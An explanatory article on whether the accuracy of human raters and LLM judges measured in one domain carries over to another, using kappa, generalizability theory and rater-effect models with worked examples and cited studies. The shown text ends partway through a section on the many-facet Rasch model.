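# Whether an evaluator's measured reliability transfers across tasks and domains

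## What it means for an evaluator's reliability to transfer

An evaluator is a person or model that scores, ranks or judges someone else's work, such as an examiner marking essays or a doctor reviewing a colleague's scans. Large language models now do much of this work too, often grading the output of other models, and a model in this role is called an LLM judge. The usual way to test an evaluator is to provide cases with known answers and count how often the evaluator's verdicts match them.

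Suppose a school tests an evaluator on 200 short history answers that teachers have already marked right or wrong, and it agrees with the teachers on 170 of them, or 85%. If the school then uses the same evaluator on chemistry answers that nobody has marked, can it still expect the evaluator to agree with teachers 85% of the time?

People make this inference nearly every time they use an evaluator, because evaluators are most useful where there are no marked answers, as with chemistry at this school. Whether the inference is sound depends on what went into the 85%. It also depends on how the school plans to use the number, since "the reliability transfers" can mean three different things, and one can be true while the others are false.

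### What the test measures

The 200 marked answers are a gold set, a collection of cases with accepted answers for testing an evaluator. Accuracy is how closely the evaluator's verdicts match those answers. The accepted answer is a fact in arithmetic but an expert judgment in essay marking. *Rater effects* (Eckes, 2017) describes how a group of experts typically agrees on "benchmark ratings" for typical pieces of work, against which testers then compare other raters' scores. *A Tale of Two Models* (Engelhard, Wang and Wind, 2018) used this method with 100 essays by seventh-grade students. Three experts supplied the accepted scores, and the accuracy of each of 20 working raters was the distance between that rater's scores and the experts'. An evaluator can therefore look worse in a new area partly because the experts there are less sure of their judgments.

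Consistency is how closely an evaluator's verdicts match its own earlier verdicts on the same cases. Psychometricians, who study the measurement of abilities and traits, often call this "reliability", though in ordinary speech a reliable evaluator is one who gets things right. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measures consistency in LLM judges by running 50 trials per question in each of two formats. But Tinsley and Weiss (1975) point out in *Interrater Reliability and Agreement of Subjective Judgments* that three raters could each consistently repeat their own scores and still disagree completely with one another.

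LLM judges can be consistent without being accurate. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on sets of paired answers. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was the most consistent of those they ran repeatedly, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively right, it matched the accepted answer only 64.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A school could measure a judge's consistency in chemistry without any marked answers. Low consistency would rule out high accuracy, but a highly consistent judge could still be inaccurate.

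The domain, task and format can each change between an evaluator's test and its actual use. The domain is the subject matter, such as history or chemistry. The task is the kind of judgment, such as whether a claim is true or whether an explanation is clear. The format is the form of the verdict, which might be a score out of ten, a pass or fail, or a choice between two answers.

An evaluator's reliability can change with the task even when the criterion has the same name. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, had three LLM judges rate "factual correctness" in both answers to questions and summaries. Chance-corrected agreement among the judges was 0.68 for the answers and 0.55 for the summaries. Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, but when judges disagree, they cannot all be right. The judging format also matters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* reports that making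 a judge choose between two answers, instead of scoring each separately, can overstate the evidence that one is better.

### Harsh raters and muddled raters

The table below gives invented scores out of ten for five essays. Rater 1 scores every essay one point too low. Rater 2 is right on average but ranks the best essay last and the worst essay first.

| | Accepted score | Rater 1 | Rater 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
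| Essay A | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Essay B | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Essay C | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Essay D | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Essay E | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Exact matches | | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Pairs of essays in the right order | | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

Rater 2 does better when the test counts exact matches, but Rater 1 does better when the test is to pick the better of two essays. The raters and essays are the same in both tests, so the change of format alone reverses the result.

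Rater 1's problem is severity, the tendency to score lower than other raters would. It is easier to fix than Rater 2's problem, because adding a point to every score makes Rater 1 perfect and no such adjustment would correct Rater 2. Tinsley and Weiss give a similar example, in which three imaginary judges rank ten counselors in the same order but give average scores of 3, 5 and 7. The intraclass correlation, a standard coefficient of agreement between raters, is 1.00 for these scores if one ignores the difference in level and 0.18 if one counts it as error. The higher figure is appropriate when every judge rates every counselor and only the ranking matters. If different judges rate different counselors, the difference in level should count as error, because a counselor's score then depends on who did the rating.

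Severity is one of several rating habits that have nothing to do with the quality of the case being rated. Psychometricians call these habits rater effects, and Eckes reports that severity (with its opposite, leniency) is generally considered the most pervasive and damaging of them. Some raters cluster their scores around the middle of the scale. Some let a general impression influence their score on every separate criterion, which is called the halo effect. Others are harsh on one type of task and lenient on another, which makes test results harder to transfer. Psychometric models can estimate a rater's severity and subtract it, but a one-point correction learned on history essays only works for chemistry if the rater is a point too harsh there as well.

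### What 85% agreement is worth

Two observers can agree on most cases even when one of them is not really observing anything. In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, Bland imagines an observer who answers "No" to all of 100 cases. If a second observer answers "No" to 80 of them, the two agree 80% of the time.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. Write p for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each party uses each verdict. Then

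κ = (p − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0, which is what Bland's "No" observer gets.

In the school's history test, suppose half the answers are right and the evaluator passes half of them. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and

κ = (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70

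In chemistry, suppose that about 82% of the answers are right and the evaluator passes about 82%. Chance agreement is now about 0.82 × 0.82 + 0.18 × 0.18, or 0.70. If the evaluator again matches 85% of the true answers,

κ = (0.85 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.50

The same 85% score means much less in chemistry. An evaluator that passed every chemistry answer unread would score 82%, only three points lower.

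Real data can be more lopsided than this. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, analyzed two veterinary examiners' left-eye verdicts on whether 60 dogs were fit for breeding. The examiners agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. But they passed nearly all the dogs, so the agreement expected by chance was 86% and kappa was only 0.18. Of the eight dogs that at least one examiner failed, only one was failed by both. When Kowalska and colleagues rearranged the numbers to make passes and fails about equally common, while keeping 53 agreements, kappa was 0.77.

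Bland stresses that kappa is specific to a population because it depends on the mix of cases, so a kappa measured on one task may not hold on another. Take an evaluator who is right 85% of the time on good and bad answers alike. With equal numbers of each, kappa is 0.70. With nine good answers for every bad one, it falls to about 0.46, even though the evaluator is just as accurate on each kind of answer. Its rejections do become less trustworthy. Out of 1,000 answers, 900 of them good, it rejects 85 bad ones and 135 good ones, so most of its rejections are mistakes. One needs to know the mix of cases in both settings before attributing a drop in kappa to worse judging.

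### Level, order and error pattern

The claim that an evaluator's accuracy transfers may mean that the accuracy stays about the same, so that an evaluator who is 85% accurate in history is also about 85% accurate in chemistry. It may instead mean that the ranking of several evaluators stays the same, so that the most accurate in history is also the most accurate in chemistry, even if their scores change. Or it may mean that an evaluator makes the same kinds of errors in both subjects, such as accepting fluent but wrong answers.

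Evaluators can keep the same ranking from one subject to another even when their accuracy changes. The three invented evaluators below mark answers right or wrong in subjects where half the answers are right, so a coin flip would score 50%.

| Evaluator | Accuracy in history | Accuracy in chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| P | 85% | 60% |
| Q | 80% | 56% |
| R | 75% | 52% |

The history test was good enough for the school to choose one of the three. But if the school lets P mark chemistry unsupervised because of the 85%, it will get 40 wrong verdicts in every hundred instead of the 15 it expected.

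Real judges can lose accuracy on a new test set and still keep their ranking. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven LLM judges, all models from 2024 and 2025, on JudgeBench and on JudgeBench-Pro, an adversarial counterpart with features planted to mislead. A judge got credit for a pair only if it picked the better answer in both orders of presentation. Accuracy fell by 30.7 points on average, but the ranking of the seven judges did not change. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 66.4% to 15.6% and was still fourth. The underlying tasks in the two sets are similar, though, so the ranking was probably easier to preserve here than it would be in a move from history to chemistry.

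Norman and colleagues present a harder case, in which judges with similar scores on one set scored very differently on another. Their sets include MT-Bench, whose labels record which response people preferred, and JudgeBench, whose labels record which response is objectively correct. All 21 judges matched between 79% and 85% of the MT-Bench labels, excluding ties. On JudgeBench, the same judges ranged from 64.5% to 96.4%. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 84.1% and 84.9% on MT-Bench, but 66.4% and 96.4% on JudgeBench. Someone who knew only that a judge had scored about 85% on MT-Bench could not have predicted which of these JudgeBench scores it would get. The MT-Bench ranking also offered little guidance, because all 21 judges scored within about six points of each other.

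Error patterns are the most useful findings to transfer, since a school that knows its evaluator's weakness can have a teacher check only the answers it affects. They are also the hardest to establish. On one set of difficult pairs, Li and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best judge overall, was 11.3 points worse than Claude Haiku 4.5 at spotting answers that left out an important qualification. On a second difficult set, Sonnet did slightly better than Haiku. The weakness may not have transferred, or it may never have existed. The first set contained only pairs that at least one of the judges had got wrong, and the second had only 30 pairs of the relevant kind.

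### Trait or task

Most disagreements about transfer stem from different views on whether accuracy is a stable trait that an evaluator keeps from job to job or is specific to the task. On the second view, an evaluator can be a good judge of particular material with a particular instrument, but not a good judge in general.

Psychologists argued for years over whether the ability to judge other people is general. In a thesis, Grossman had judges watch filmed interviews with six people and make predictions about them, and concluded that sensitivity to others is a general ability. Other researchers gave up on that idea and held that judging ability exists only in specific instances.

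The two views predict different results if fifty evaluators are all tested in both history and chemistry. If accuracy is a trait, the two sets of scores should correlate strongly, and a school could reasonably use the history test to choose a chemistry marker. If accuracy is specific to the task, the correlation should be near zero. Doubling the number of history questions would then give a more precise estimate of accuracy in history but wouldn't help with chemistry, for which the school would need chemistry answers. Intermediate correlations are also possible, and some statistical models split an evaluator's accuracy into a general part and a part specific to the domain.

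The trait view would be weakened if evaluators ranked differently in reliability from one domain to another. A sharp drop in reliability on chemistry does not count against it, because chemistry may be harder for every evaluator. A W. W. Norton textbook makes the same distinction in discussing personality psychology's dispute over whether character or circumstance explains behavior. It says that personality appears in lasting differences between people, even though people can act differently from one situation to the next.

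Even then, noise in the tests lowers the correlation between their scores. Grossman's test had a psychometric reliability of 0.59. Two tests of that quality could measure exactly the same skill and their scores would still correlate at only about 0.59, so a middling correlation is weaker evidence for specificity than it looks. A high correlation can also mislead, by making skill look more general than it is. Rater 1, who scores everything a point too harshly, would get no exact matches in either history or chemistry, and that consistency would reflect a stable severity rather than skill.

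## Separating general accuracy from accuracy on one task

Suppose the school tests fifty evaluators in both history and biology, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.33. A correlation that low could reflect either subject-specific skill or noisy tests, so the school must estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each. Psychometricians do this with generalizability theory.

### Making the evaluator the thing measured

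Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser's *Theory of Generalizability* (1963) treated reliability as a question of how well one can generalize from a single observation to a "universe" of observations. According to Brennan and Liao's *Generalizability Theory References* (2020), most researchers date the theory to a 1972 book by Cronbach and three colleagues, who had done most of the research in the 1960s.

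An evaluator's history score is one observation from a larger universe of possible scores. That universe could be the scores the same evaluator would get on other history answers, or the scores it would get in every school subject. In his teaching module *Generalizability Theory*, Brennan stresses that the investigator chooses the universe. One investigator might accept only college instructors with a PhD in English as raters, while another might accept a wider group. A reliability figure is hard to interpret unless we know which universe the investigator had in mind.

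Most applications of generalizability theory measure the people who take a test. *Using Generalizability Theory and Many-Facet Rasch Model to Evaluate In-Basket Tests* (Li, Pan and Wang, 2021) studied 78 candidates for management jobs, whom five raters scored on five abilities. Differences between candidates made up 53% of the variance in scores. Another 30% came from candidates being better at some abilities than others, and 3% came from differences in rater severity. The analysis treats the raters only as a source of error.

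To study an evaluator, one has to treat it as the thing measured, its accuracy on a gold set as the score, and domains and test questions as the sources of error. Without this change of roles, a reliability coefficient can be nearly useless as a guide to the evaluator. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short science answers against ten-item checklists. KR-20, a standard reliability coefficient, was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulations that held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

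People read such coefficients as measures of the judge's ability. For example, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) interprets a low value of a related coefficient as a sign that a model lacks the basic capability to judge. Zhu objects that this coefficient also depends on how varied the scored samples are.

### The parts of an accuracy score

Write A(e,d) for the accuracy of evaluator e on a test in domain d. The model splits it into five parts:

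A(e,d) = m + D(d) + G(e) + S(e,d) + error

Here m is the average accuracy over all evaluators and domains. D(d) is the domain effect, which is negative for domains that are harder for everyone. G(e) is the evaluator's general accuracy, the advantage or handicap it has in every domain. S(e,d) is its domain-specific accuracy, the further advantage or handicap it has in domain d. The error is chance variation from which cases the tester drew.

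Now take the scores of many evaluators in two domains. D(d) is the same for every evaluator, so it can't affect a correlation across evaluators. The model assumes that domain-specific accuracy and error in one domain are unrelated to those in the other. Only G(e) appears in both sets of scores, which makes the covariance between them equal to the variance of G. If the variances are the same in both domains, the expected correlation is

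r = var(G) / [var(G) + var(S) + var(error)]

The formula's weakest part is its assumption about S. An evaluator with a particular skill in history probably has some of the same skill in politics, so accuracy on related subjects should correlate more strongly than the formula predicts. G also includes anything that helps an evaluator on every test, so if all the tests are multiple choice, skill at multiple choice counts as general accuracy. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, compared 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found cases of this, in which benchmarks with the same design correlated more strongly than benchmarks with the same stated subject.

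The domain effect does not affect the correlation, but it matters for predicting an actual score. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on ratings by language models, therefore gives a generalizability coefficient for rankings and a dependability coefficient for actual scores. Shifts that raise or lower all the scores together count as error only in the dependability coefficient.

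### Fifty evaluators, two subjects

Suppose the fifty evaluators average 80% in both history and biology. General accuracy and domain-specific accuracy each have a standard deviation of 4 points, and so a variance of 16. The sampling variance of a percentage score p on n right-or-wrong verdicts is about p(100 − p)/n. For a score of 80% on 100 verdicts, this is 80 × 20 / 100, or 16. The expected correlation between the history and biology scores is therefore 16/(16 + 16 + 16), or 0.33. Longer tests reduce only the sampling variance.

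| Answers in each test | Sampling variance | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.50 |

Gold sets in current research fall within this range. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) audits LLM judges with gold sets of 419 and 200 examples.

The school can't observe the variances of G and S directly, but it can work backward from the scores. In this example the history scores have a variance of 48 and a covariance of 16 with the biology scores. The covariance is the general variance, which leaves 32. The sampling formula accounts for 16 of that, and the remaining 16 is domain-specific. (If all fifty evaluators mark the same 100 answers, the formula slightly overstates the noise, because an unlucky draw of hard answers lowers everyone's score together.)

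Fifty evaluators are barely enough to separate general accuracy from accuracy on one task. With that sample size, an observed correlation of 0.33 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.06 to 0.56. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether one composite score could represent a model's safety, using a generalizability analysis of only six language models on four safety benchmarks. The generalizability coefficient was 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879. Gringras concludes that nobody should base a deployment decision on the composite, but the interval is also too wide to show that safety isn't general.

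### From a history score to a chemistry score

One of the fifty evaluators scores 90% on the 100 history answers, ten points above average. General accuracy, skill specific to history and luck have equal variances, so the best guess is that each contributed about 3.3 of those points. Only the general part should carry over to chemistry, so if evaluators average 65% there, this one should score about 68%.

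That estimate is rough. One history test reduces the variance of the evaluator's general accuracy only from 16 to 10.7, and it provides no information about any special strength or weakness in chemistry, which adds another 16. The total is 26.7, for a standard deviation of 5.2 points, so the evaluator's true accuracy in chemistry could easily be 60% or 75%. The history test moved the estimate by three points but reduced the standard deviation by only half a point, from 5.7.

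The test is somewhat more useful for choosing between evaluators. If a second evaluator scored 80% in history, the one that scored 90% has about a 68% chance of being more accurate in chemistry, so even a ten-point lead is far from conclusive.

A school needs a source for the 65% average, such as earlier chemistry tests of other evaluators. Without that average, it can predict only that this evaluator will be about three points above average. Marking a few chemistry answers would help with both problems, and a later section shows how to add those results to the prediction.

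### What testing in more subjects buys

Suppose the school tests its evaluators in several subjects before using them in chemistry, with 100 answers per subject, and averages each evaluator's scores relative to the subject averages. Domain-specific strengths and luck partly cancel in the average, and general accuracy does not. With k subjects, the correlation between this average and true accuracy in a new subject is

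r = var(G) / √{[var(G) + (var(S) + var(error))/k] × [var(G) + var(S)]}

| Subjects tested | Correlation with true accuracy in a new subject |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.63 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 |

The figure for one subject is 0.41 instead of 0.33 because the comparison is now with true accuracy in the new subject, which has no sampling error.

In this example, adding subjects helps more than adding answers in one subject. A history test of unlimited length would correlate at 0.50 with true accuracy in chemistry, and 100 answers in history plus 100 in biology would do equally well. If the school can get only 100 marked answers, it should take 25 from each of four subjects. That gives a correlation of 0.47, the same as 400 answers in history alone.

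No amount of testing outside chemistry can raise the correlation above 0.71 or bring the standard deviation of the prediction below 4 points. Even if the school knew each evaluator's general accuracy exactly, half the variance in true chemistry accuracy would still be specific to chemistry.

Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, found a similar ceiling in real data. Anand measured AI systems and treated LLM judges as a source of error, so judges take the place of school subjects in the formula. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems. With a single judge, the generalizability coefficient on MT-Bench questions could not exceed 0.60, however many questions the systems answered. Reaching 0.80 with thirty questions would have taken 25 judges. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.798 when Anand kept only the six current-generation judges.

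The reliability coefficient is higher for a school that plans to use an evaluator only in history and biology. An evaluator's average over the two 100-answer tests has a variance of 32, of which 16 is general, 8 is domain-specific and 8 is noise. If the average has to represent every subject, only the general part is signal, and the coefficient is 16/32, or 0.50. If it has to represent only history and biology, the domain-specific part is also signal, and the coefficient rises to 24/32, or 0.75. The scores are the same in both cases, so anyone who quotes the 0.75 should state that it covers only those two subjects.

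### How specific human performance can be

The variances in the worked example are invented, but real ones can be even less favorable to transfer. *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments* (Shavelson, Gao and Baxter, 1993) applied the same arithmetic to people doing practical tasks. Schoolchildren identified the contents of "mystery boxes" by building electric circuits, Navy machinist's mates operated equipment in a ship's engine room, and Marine riflemen performed CPR and measured distances on maps. The person-by-task share in the table below corresponds to domain-specific accuracy. It is large when some people do better at one task and others at another.

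| Group | Person-by-task share of variance | Coefficient from one task | Tasks needed for about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science students | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Mathematics students | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| California science assessment | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

The evaluators in the worked example resemble the Californian students. Their coefficient from one subject is 0.33, and they would need tests in eight subjects to reach 0.80. In all five groups the raters added almost no error, so adding raters would have helped little. Shavelson and colleagues also found that using similar tasks didn't solve the problem, since students who did well on one mystery box often did badly on another.

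These results are about doing tasks, and judging might be more or less general. Part of the person-by-task share may also have nothing to do with tasks. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a later paper by the same research group, addresses a 1997 objection by Cronbach and others that when each person does each task only once, a weakness at the task can't be distinguished from a bad day. Shavelson and colleagues had retested 26 of the science students, in May and October. The largest source of variance, at 59%, was students doing better at one task on one occasion and at the other task on the other occasion. Steady differences between tasks accounted for 32%.

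The same problem affects evaluators. If a teacher marks history on Monday and biology on Friday, tiredness on Friday will look like a weakness in biology. To separate the two, the school would have to test the teacher at least twice in each subject.

### Low correlations from short tests

With 25 answers per test, the history and biology scores in the worked example would correlate at just 0.17, and the school might well conclude that judging skill doesn't transfer. The correction for attenuation estimates what the correlation would be without the noise:

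corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that isn't sampling error. For the 25-answer tests it is 32/96, or 0.33, and dividing the observed correlation of 0.17 by 0.33 gives about 0.50. For the 100-answer tests it is 32/48, or 0.67, and dividing the observed correlation of 0.33 by 0.67 also gives about 0.50. Both results match the correlation for tests of unlimited length. The corrected correlation is still well below 1 because the correction removes sampling error but not the effect of domain-specific accuracy.

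Much of the noise comes from which answers the tester drew, and the correction works only if the reliability figure includes that noise. An LLM judge that marks the same 100 answers five times may get nearly the same score each time, which looks like a reliability close to 1, but rerunning the judge doesn't change which answers were drawn. Repeated runs can also fail to produce new verdicts. Anand found that 99.8% of the repeat verdicts were initially exact copies of earlier ones, because a gateway between the researchers and the models was storing responses.

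A high correlation, even after correction for unreliability, can hide a bias. In Kishore's tutorial, which uses simulated data, a panel of language models correlates at 0.88 with the average of three human raters. The reliabilities are 0.93 for the panel and 0.87 for the human average, so the corrected correlation is about 0.98. But Kishore had built in a preference for long answers, and for each standard deviation increase in length, the panel gave an extra 0.23 points relative to the humans on a six-point scale.

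Corrected correlations are also wrong for predicting how a particular evaluator will do, because they describe perfect tests and the school has only a noisy score. The evaluator with 90% in history still has an expected advantage of 3.3 points in chemistry, whereas the corrected correlation would give 5.

### Low correlations after selection

Suppose the school keeps only the ten evaluators with the best history scores and then correlates those scores with their biology scores. If scores follow a normal curve, the expected correlation among the ten is about 0.16, half of what it was among all fifty. With so few evaluators, the observed correlation could easily be negative. The expected correlation falls because the ten evaluators' history scores have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, compared with 6.9 for all fifty, and differences that small are mostly due to luck and special strengths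 in history.

Psychometricians call this restriction of range. If the school selected on the history score alone and knows the spread in the full group, it can undo the effect:

r = r′u / √(1 − r′² + r′²u²)

Here r′ is the correlation in the selected group, and u is the standard deviation of history scores in the full group divided by that in the selected group. With r′ at 0.16 and u at about 2.14, the formula gives 0.33 again. The school should use 0.33 when deciding whether the history test was a good way to screen the fifty, and 0.16 when choosing among the ten who are left.

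Studies of language models often have a restricted range because they include only leading models. When Anand compared only ten current frontier models, differences between systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% of the variance in scores on three of four question sets. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) analyzed more than 50 benchmarks, most of which rank models on how well they solve problems, not how well they evaluate. Two benchmarks could agree well across a wide range of models but poorly on the best few, and they almost never agreed on the top three. Shavelson and colleagues likewise attributed one coefficient of 0.04 partly to a sample of similar students who all scored high.

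### High correlations from mixed groups

Including very weak evaluators has the opposite effect. Suppose the school adds fifty evaluators who average 60% in both history and biology and otherwise vary just as the original fifty do. The correlation across all hundred is about 0.76 but remains around 0.3 within each group, because the 20-point gap between the groups adds 100 to the general variance and nothing to the domain-specific variance. A school that saw only the 0.76 might trust the history test to pick the best of its strong evaluators, although the test is only good for separating strong evaluators from weak ones.

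Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. These correlations may partly reflect the wide range of model release dates rather than a general ability. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Opus 4.5, released in 2025, and Epoch AI points out that models so far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any test.

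Treating related models as independent evaluators can also make the evidence look stronger than it is, because versions of one model are likely to share strengths and weaknesses. Desai and colleagues therefore resampled whole model families instead of single models when they calculated confidence intervals.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend using at least ten models from across the full range of quality and reporting agreement within sets of 5, 10 and 20 models of neighboring rank. The school could similarly calculate the correlation separately for its strong and weak evaluators. If the correlation falls from 0.76 to 0.3 within each group, most of the apparent transfer came from the gap between the groups.

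## How far raters' habits and accuracy carry over between jobs and occasions

Accuracy can also seem to transfer because raters carry habits such as severity from one job to the next. Psychologists testing how well people judge one another ran into this problem in the 1950s and responded by splitting accuracy into parts.

### Four kinds of accuracy

Researchers had often scored a judge by D², the squared distance between the judge's ratings and the true scores. Cronbach, in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a paper of 1955, showed that this number mixes four kinds of error. Suppose a rater scores several employees on several skills, and let e be the rating minus the true score for one employee on one skill. If D² is an average over all the ratings, then

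D² = ē² + average of (ēₚ − ē)² + average of (ēₛ − ē)² + average of (e − ēₚ − ēₛ + ē)²

where ē is the average error over all the ratings, ēₚ is the average error for one employee and ēₛ is the average error for one skill. The table lists the four terms in order.

| Component | What a rater without this error gets right |
|---|---|
| Elevation | The average of all the scores |
| Differential elevation | How each employee compares with the others overall |
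| Stereotype accuracy | Which skills employees in general are better or worse at |
| Differential accuracy | Which employees are especially good or bad at which skills |

Two raters can have the same D² for quite different reasons, as in this invented example.

| | True score | Rater X | Rater Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, organizing | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Ann, rapport | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Ben, organizing | 4 | 3 | 5 |
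| Ben, rapport | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| D² | | 1 | 1 |

Rater X scores everyone one point too low on everything, so X's only error is in elevation. Rater Y gives everyone a 5 on everything, which is right on average, so all of Y's error is in differential accuracy. X's ratings would show an employer whether Ann or Ben should organize a conference, but Y's would not, because Y gives them both the same score.

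Borman, in *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others’ Performance Effectiveness*, argues that differential accuracy is the only appropriate measure in most situations, because people usually want to know how well a rater can rank others on a given dimension. He measures it by the correlation between a rater's scores and the true scores on that dimension. This is slightly broader than Cronbach's component, since a person's rank on a dimension such as organizing also depends on how good they are overall. Severity doesn't affect the measure, because taking a point off every score leaves the correlation unchanged. Elevation still matters where there is a pass mark, because a harsh examiner who ranks every candidate correctly will fail some who should pass.

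Borman cites work by Cline in 1964 in which the four components of accuracy were barely related to one another. In one of Cline's studies, D² correlated at only 0.25 with differential accuracy, so picking raters by D² would have produced a rather different group from picking those best at ordering people.

### When a habit looks like skill

According to Borman, Crow and Hammond found in 1957 that raters' response habits were consistent from one situation to another, but when they removed those habits and measured differential accuracy alone, its stability fell to near zero. Earlier reviewers had described a "good judge" who assessed people well in many settings. Crow and Hammond concluded that habits such as leniency and use of a narrow range of scores may well have produced that consistency.

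Raters' D² scores can correlate between situations even when their skill at ordering people doesn't carry over at all. If stable differences in severity account for three-quarters of the variation in D² scores, and the rest comes from ordering errors that are unrelated between situations, the scores will correlate at 0.75 between situations. Any stable habit could have this effect, including the tendency of some LLM judges to prefer whichever answer comes first.

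A figure near zero does not prove there is no general skill, because noisy tests could also produce it. But it does mean that a correlation between two accuracy scores is weak evidence of transferable skill unless the scores exclude the raters' habits.

### Borman's videotapes

Borman designed an experiment to avoid this problem and reported it in two papers. He expected accuracy to be more stable within a narrow range of situations, so he studied only job performance ratings and used differential accuracy as the measure.

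The raters watched 16 videotaped performances, each five to nine minutes long. In eight, a recruiter interviewed a job applicant, and in the other eight, a manager talked with a problem employee. One actor always played the applicant, another always played the employee, and 16 different actors played the recruiters and managers. Borman had decided in advance how good each performance should be on six scales for the recruiters and seven for the managers, such as "establishing rapport" and "asking relevant questions", and the scripts followed those decisions.

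Fourteen experts, half of them graduate students in psychology and half practicing industrial psychologists, then studied the scripts and rated the tapes. Their average ratings had a median correlation of 0.91 with the intended scores, although the correlation was only 0.42 on one scale. Borman used the experts' averages as the true scores. These averages are an unusually good gold set for ratings of people, because Borman could check them against the intended scores.

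For *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1977) had 146 college students rate recruiters in one session and managers in another, about a week apart, with the order balanced across students. Accuracy in the two jobs correlated at 0.46, and Borman concludes that the ability to rate performance may be somewhat specific to the situation. If scores are roughly normal, this correlation means that the more accurate of two students at rating recruiters would also be more accurate at rating managers about 65% of the time.

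Several features of the experiment make the 0.46 hard to interpret precisely:

- With only eight tapes per job, the accuracy scores are noisy. If the scores for each job had a reliability of 0.7, for example, the corrected correlation would be about 0.66.
- The students rated each job in a single session, so a bad day would look like a weakness at that job.
- Borman chose the students from 258 volunteers by inviting those whose answers to personality and ability questionnaires were furthest from average. If unusual people also vary more in accuracy, the correlation in an ordinary group would be lower.
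- The 1979 paper describes the intraclass correlation as the reliability of the "pooled" accuracy scores. If that means the average of a student's scores on both jobs, the correlation between one job and the other would be only about 0.30.

Even 0.30 is well above what Crow and Hammond found. The narrower range of situations may explain the difference, as Borman expected. But some of the stability could come from habits, because a correlation with the true scores removes the effect of severity but not of halo. A rater prone to halo will put people in the wrong order on particular skills, and will probably do so in both jobs.

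The students' rating habits partly carried over between jobs. Halo, leniency and restriction of range (using only part of the scale) were all consistent within each job. Halo and restriction of range were also reasonably consistent across the two jobs, but students who were lenient toward recruiters were not reliably lenient toward managers.

Borman also looked for traits that accurate raters share. Measures of personality, ability, interests and background explained about 17% of the variation in accuracy across both jobs, after correction for the number of measures. Accurate raters tended to be intelligent, detail-oriented and free from self-doubt. Most of the relationships between these measures and accuracy were similar in the two jobs, which is some evidence that accuracy has a general component.

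### A model of severity

Borman's result for leniency is surprising, because examiners have long had reputations as harsh or generous markers. Average marks alone can't settle whether they deserve them, since a harsh-looking examiner may simply have seen weak candidates or marked a hard task. Researchers therefore use the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates ability, difficulty and severity together. For candidate n, task i and rater j, it is

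log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = Bₙ − Dᵢ − Cⱼ − Fₖ

P(k) is the probability that the candidate gets mark k, and P(k − 1) is the probability of the mark just below. B is the candidate's ability, D the task's difficulty, C the rater's severity and F the difficulty of the step up to mark k, all measured in logits. If the only marks are pass and fail, there is just one step and F can be left out.

Suppose a candidate has an ability of 1 and the task has a difficulty of 0. If the rater has average severity (0), the log odds of a pass are 1, a 73% chance. If the rater has a severity of 1, the log odds are 0 and the chance falls to 50%.

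The model can compare raters who have never worked together if a chain of shared cases connects them. For example, if A and B have marked some of the same cases, as have B and C, and C and D, the model can place A and D on the same scale. This doesn't require accepted answers, because the model measures each rater's severity relative to other raters.

In this form, the model gives each rater the same severity on every task. It assumes that severity transfers across tasks and so can't test whether it does. Testing requires another term:

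log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = Bₙ − Dᵢ − Cⱼ − Wᵢⱼ − Fₖ

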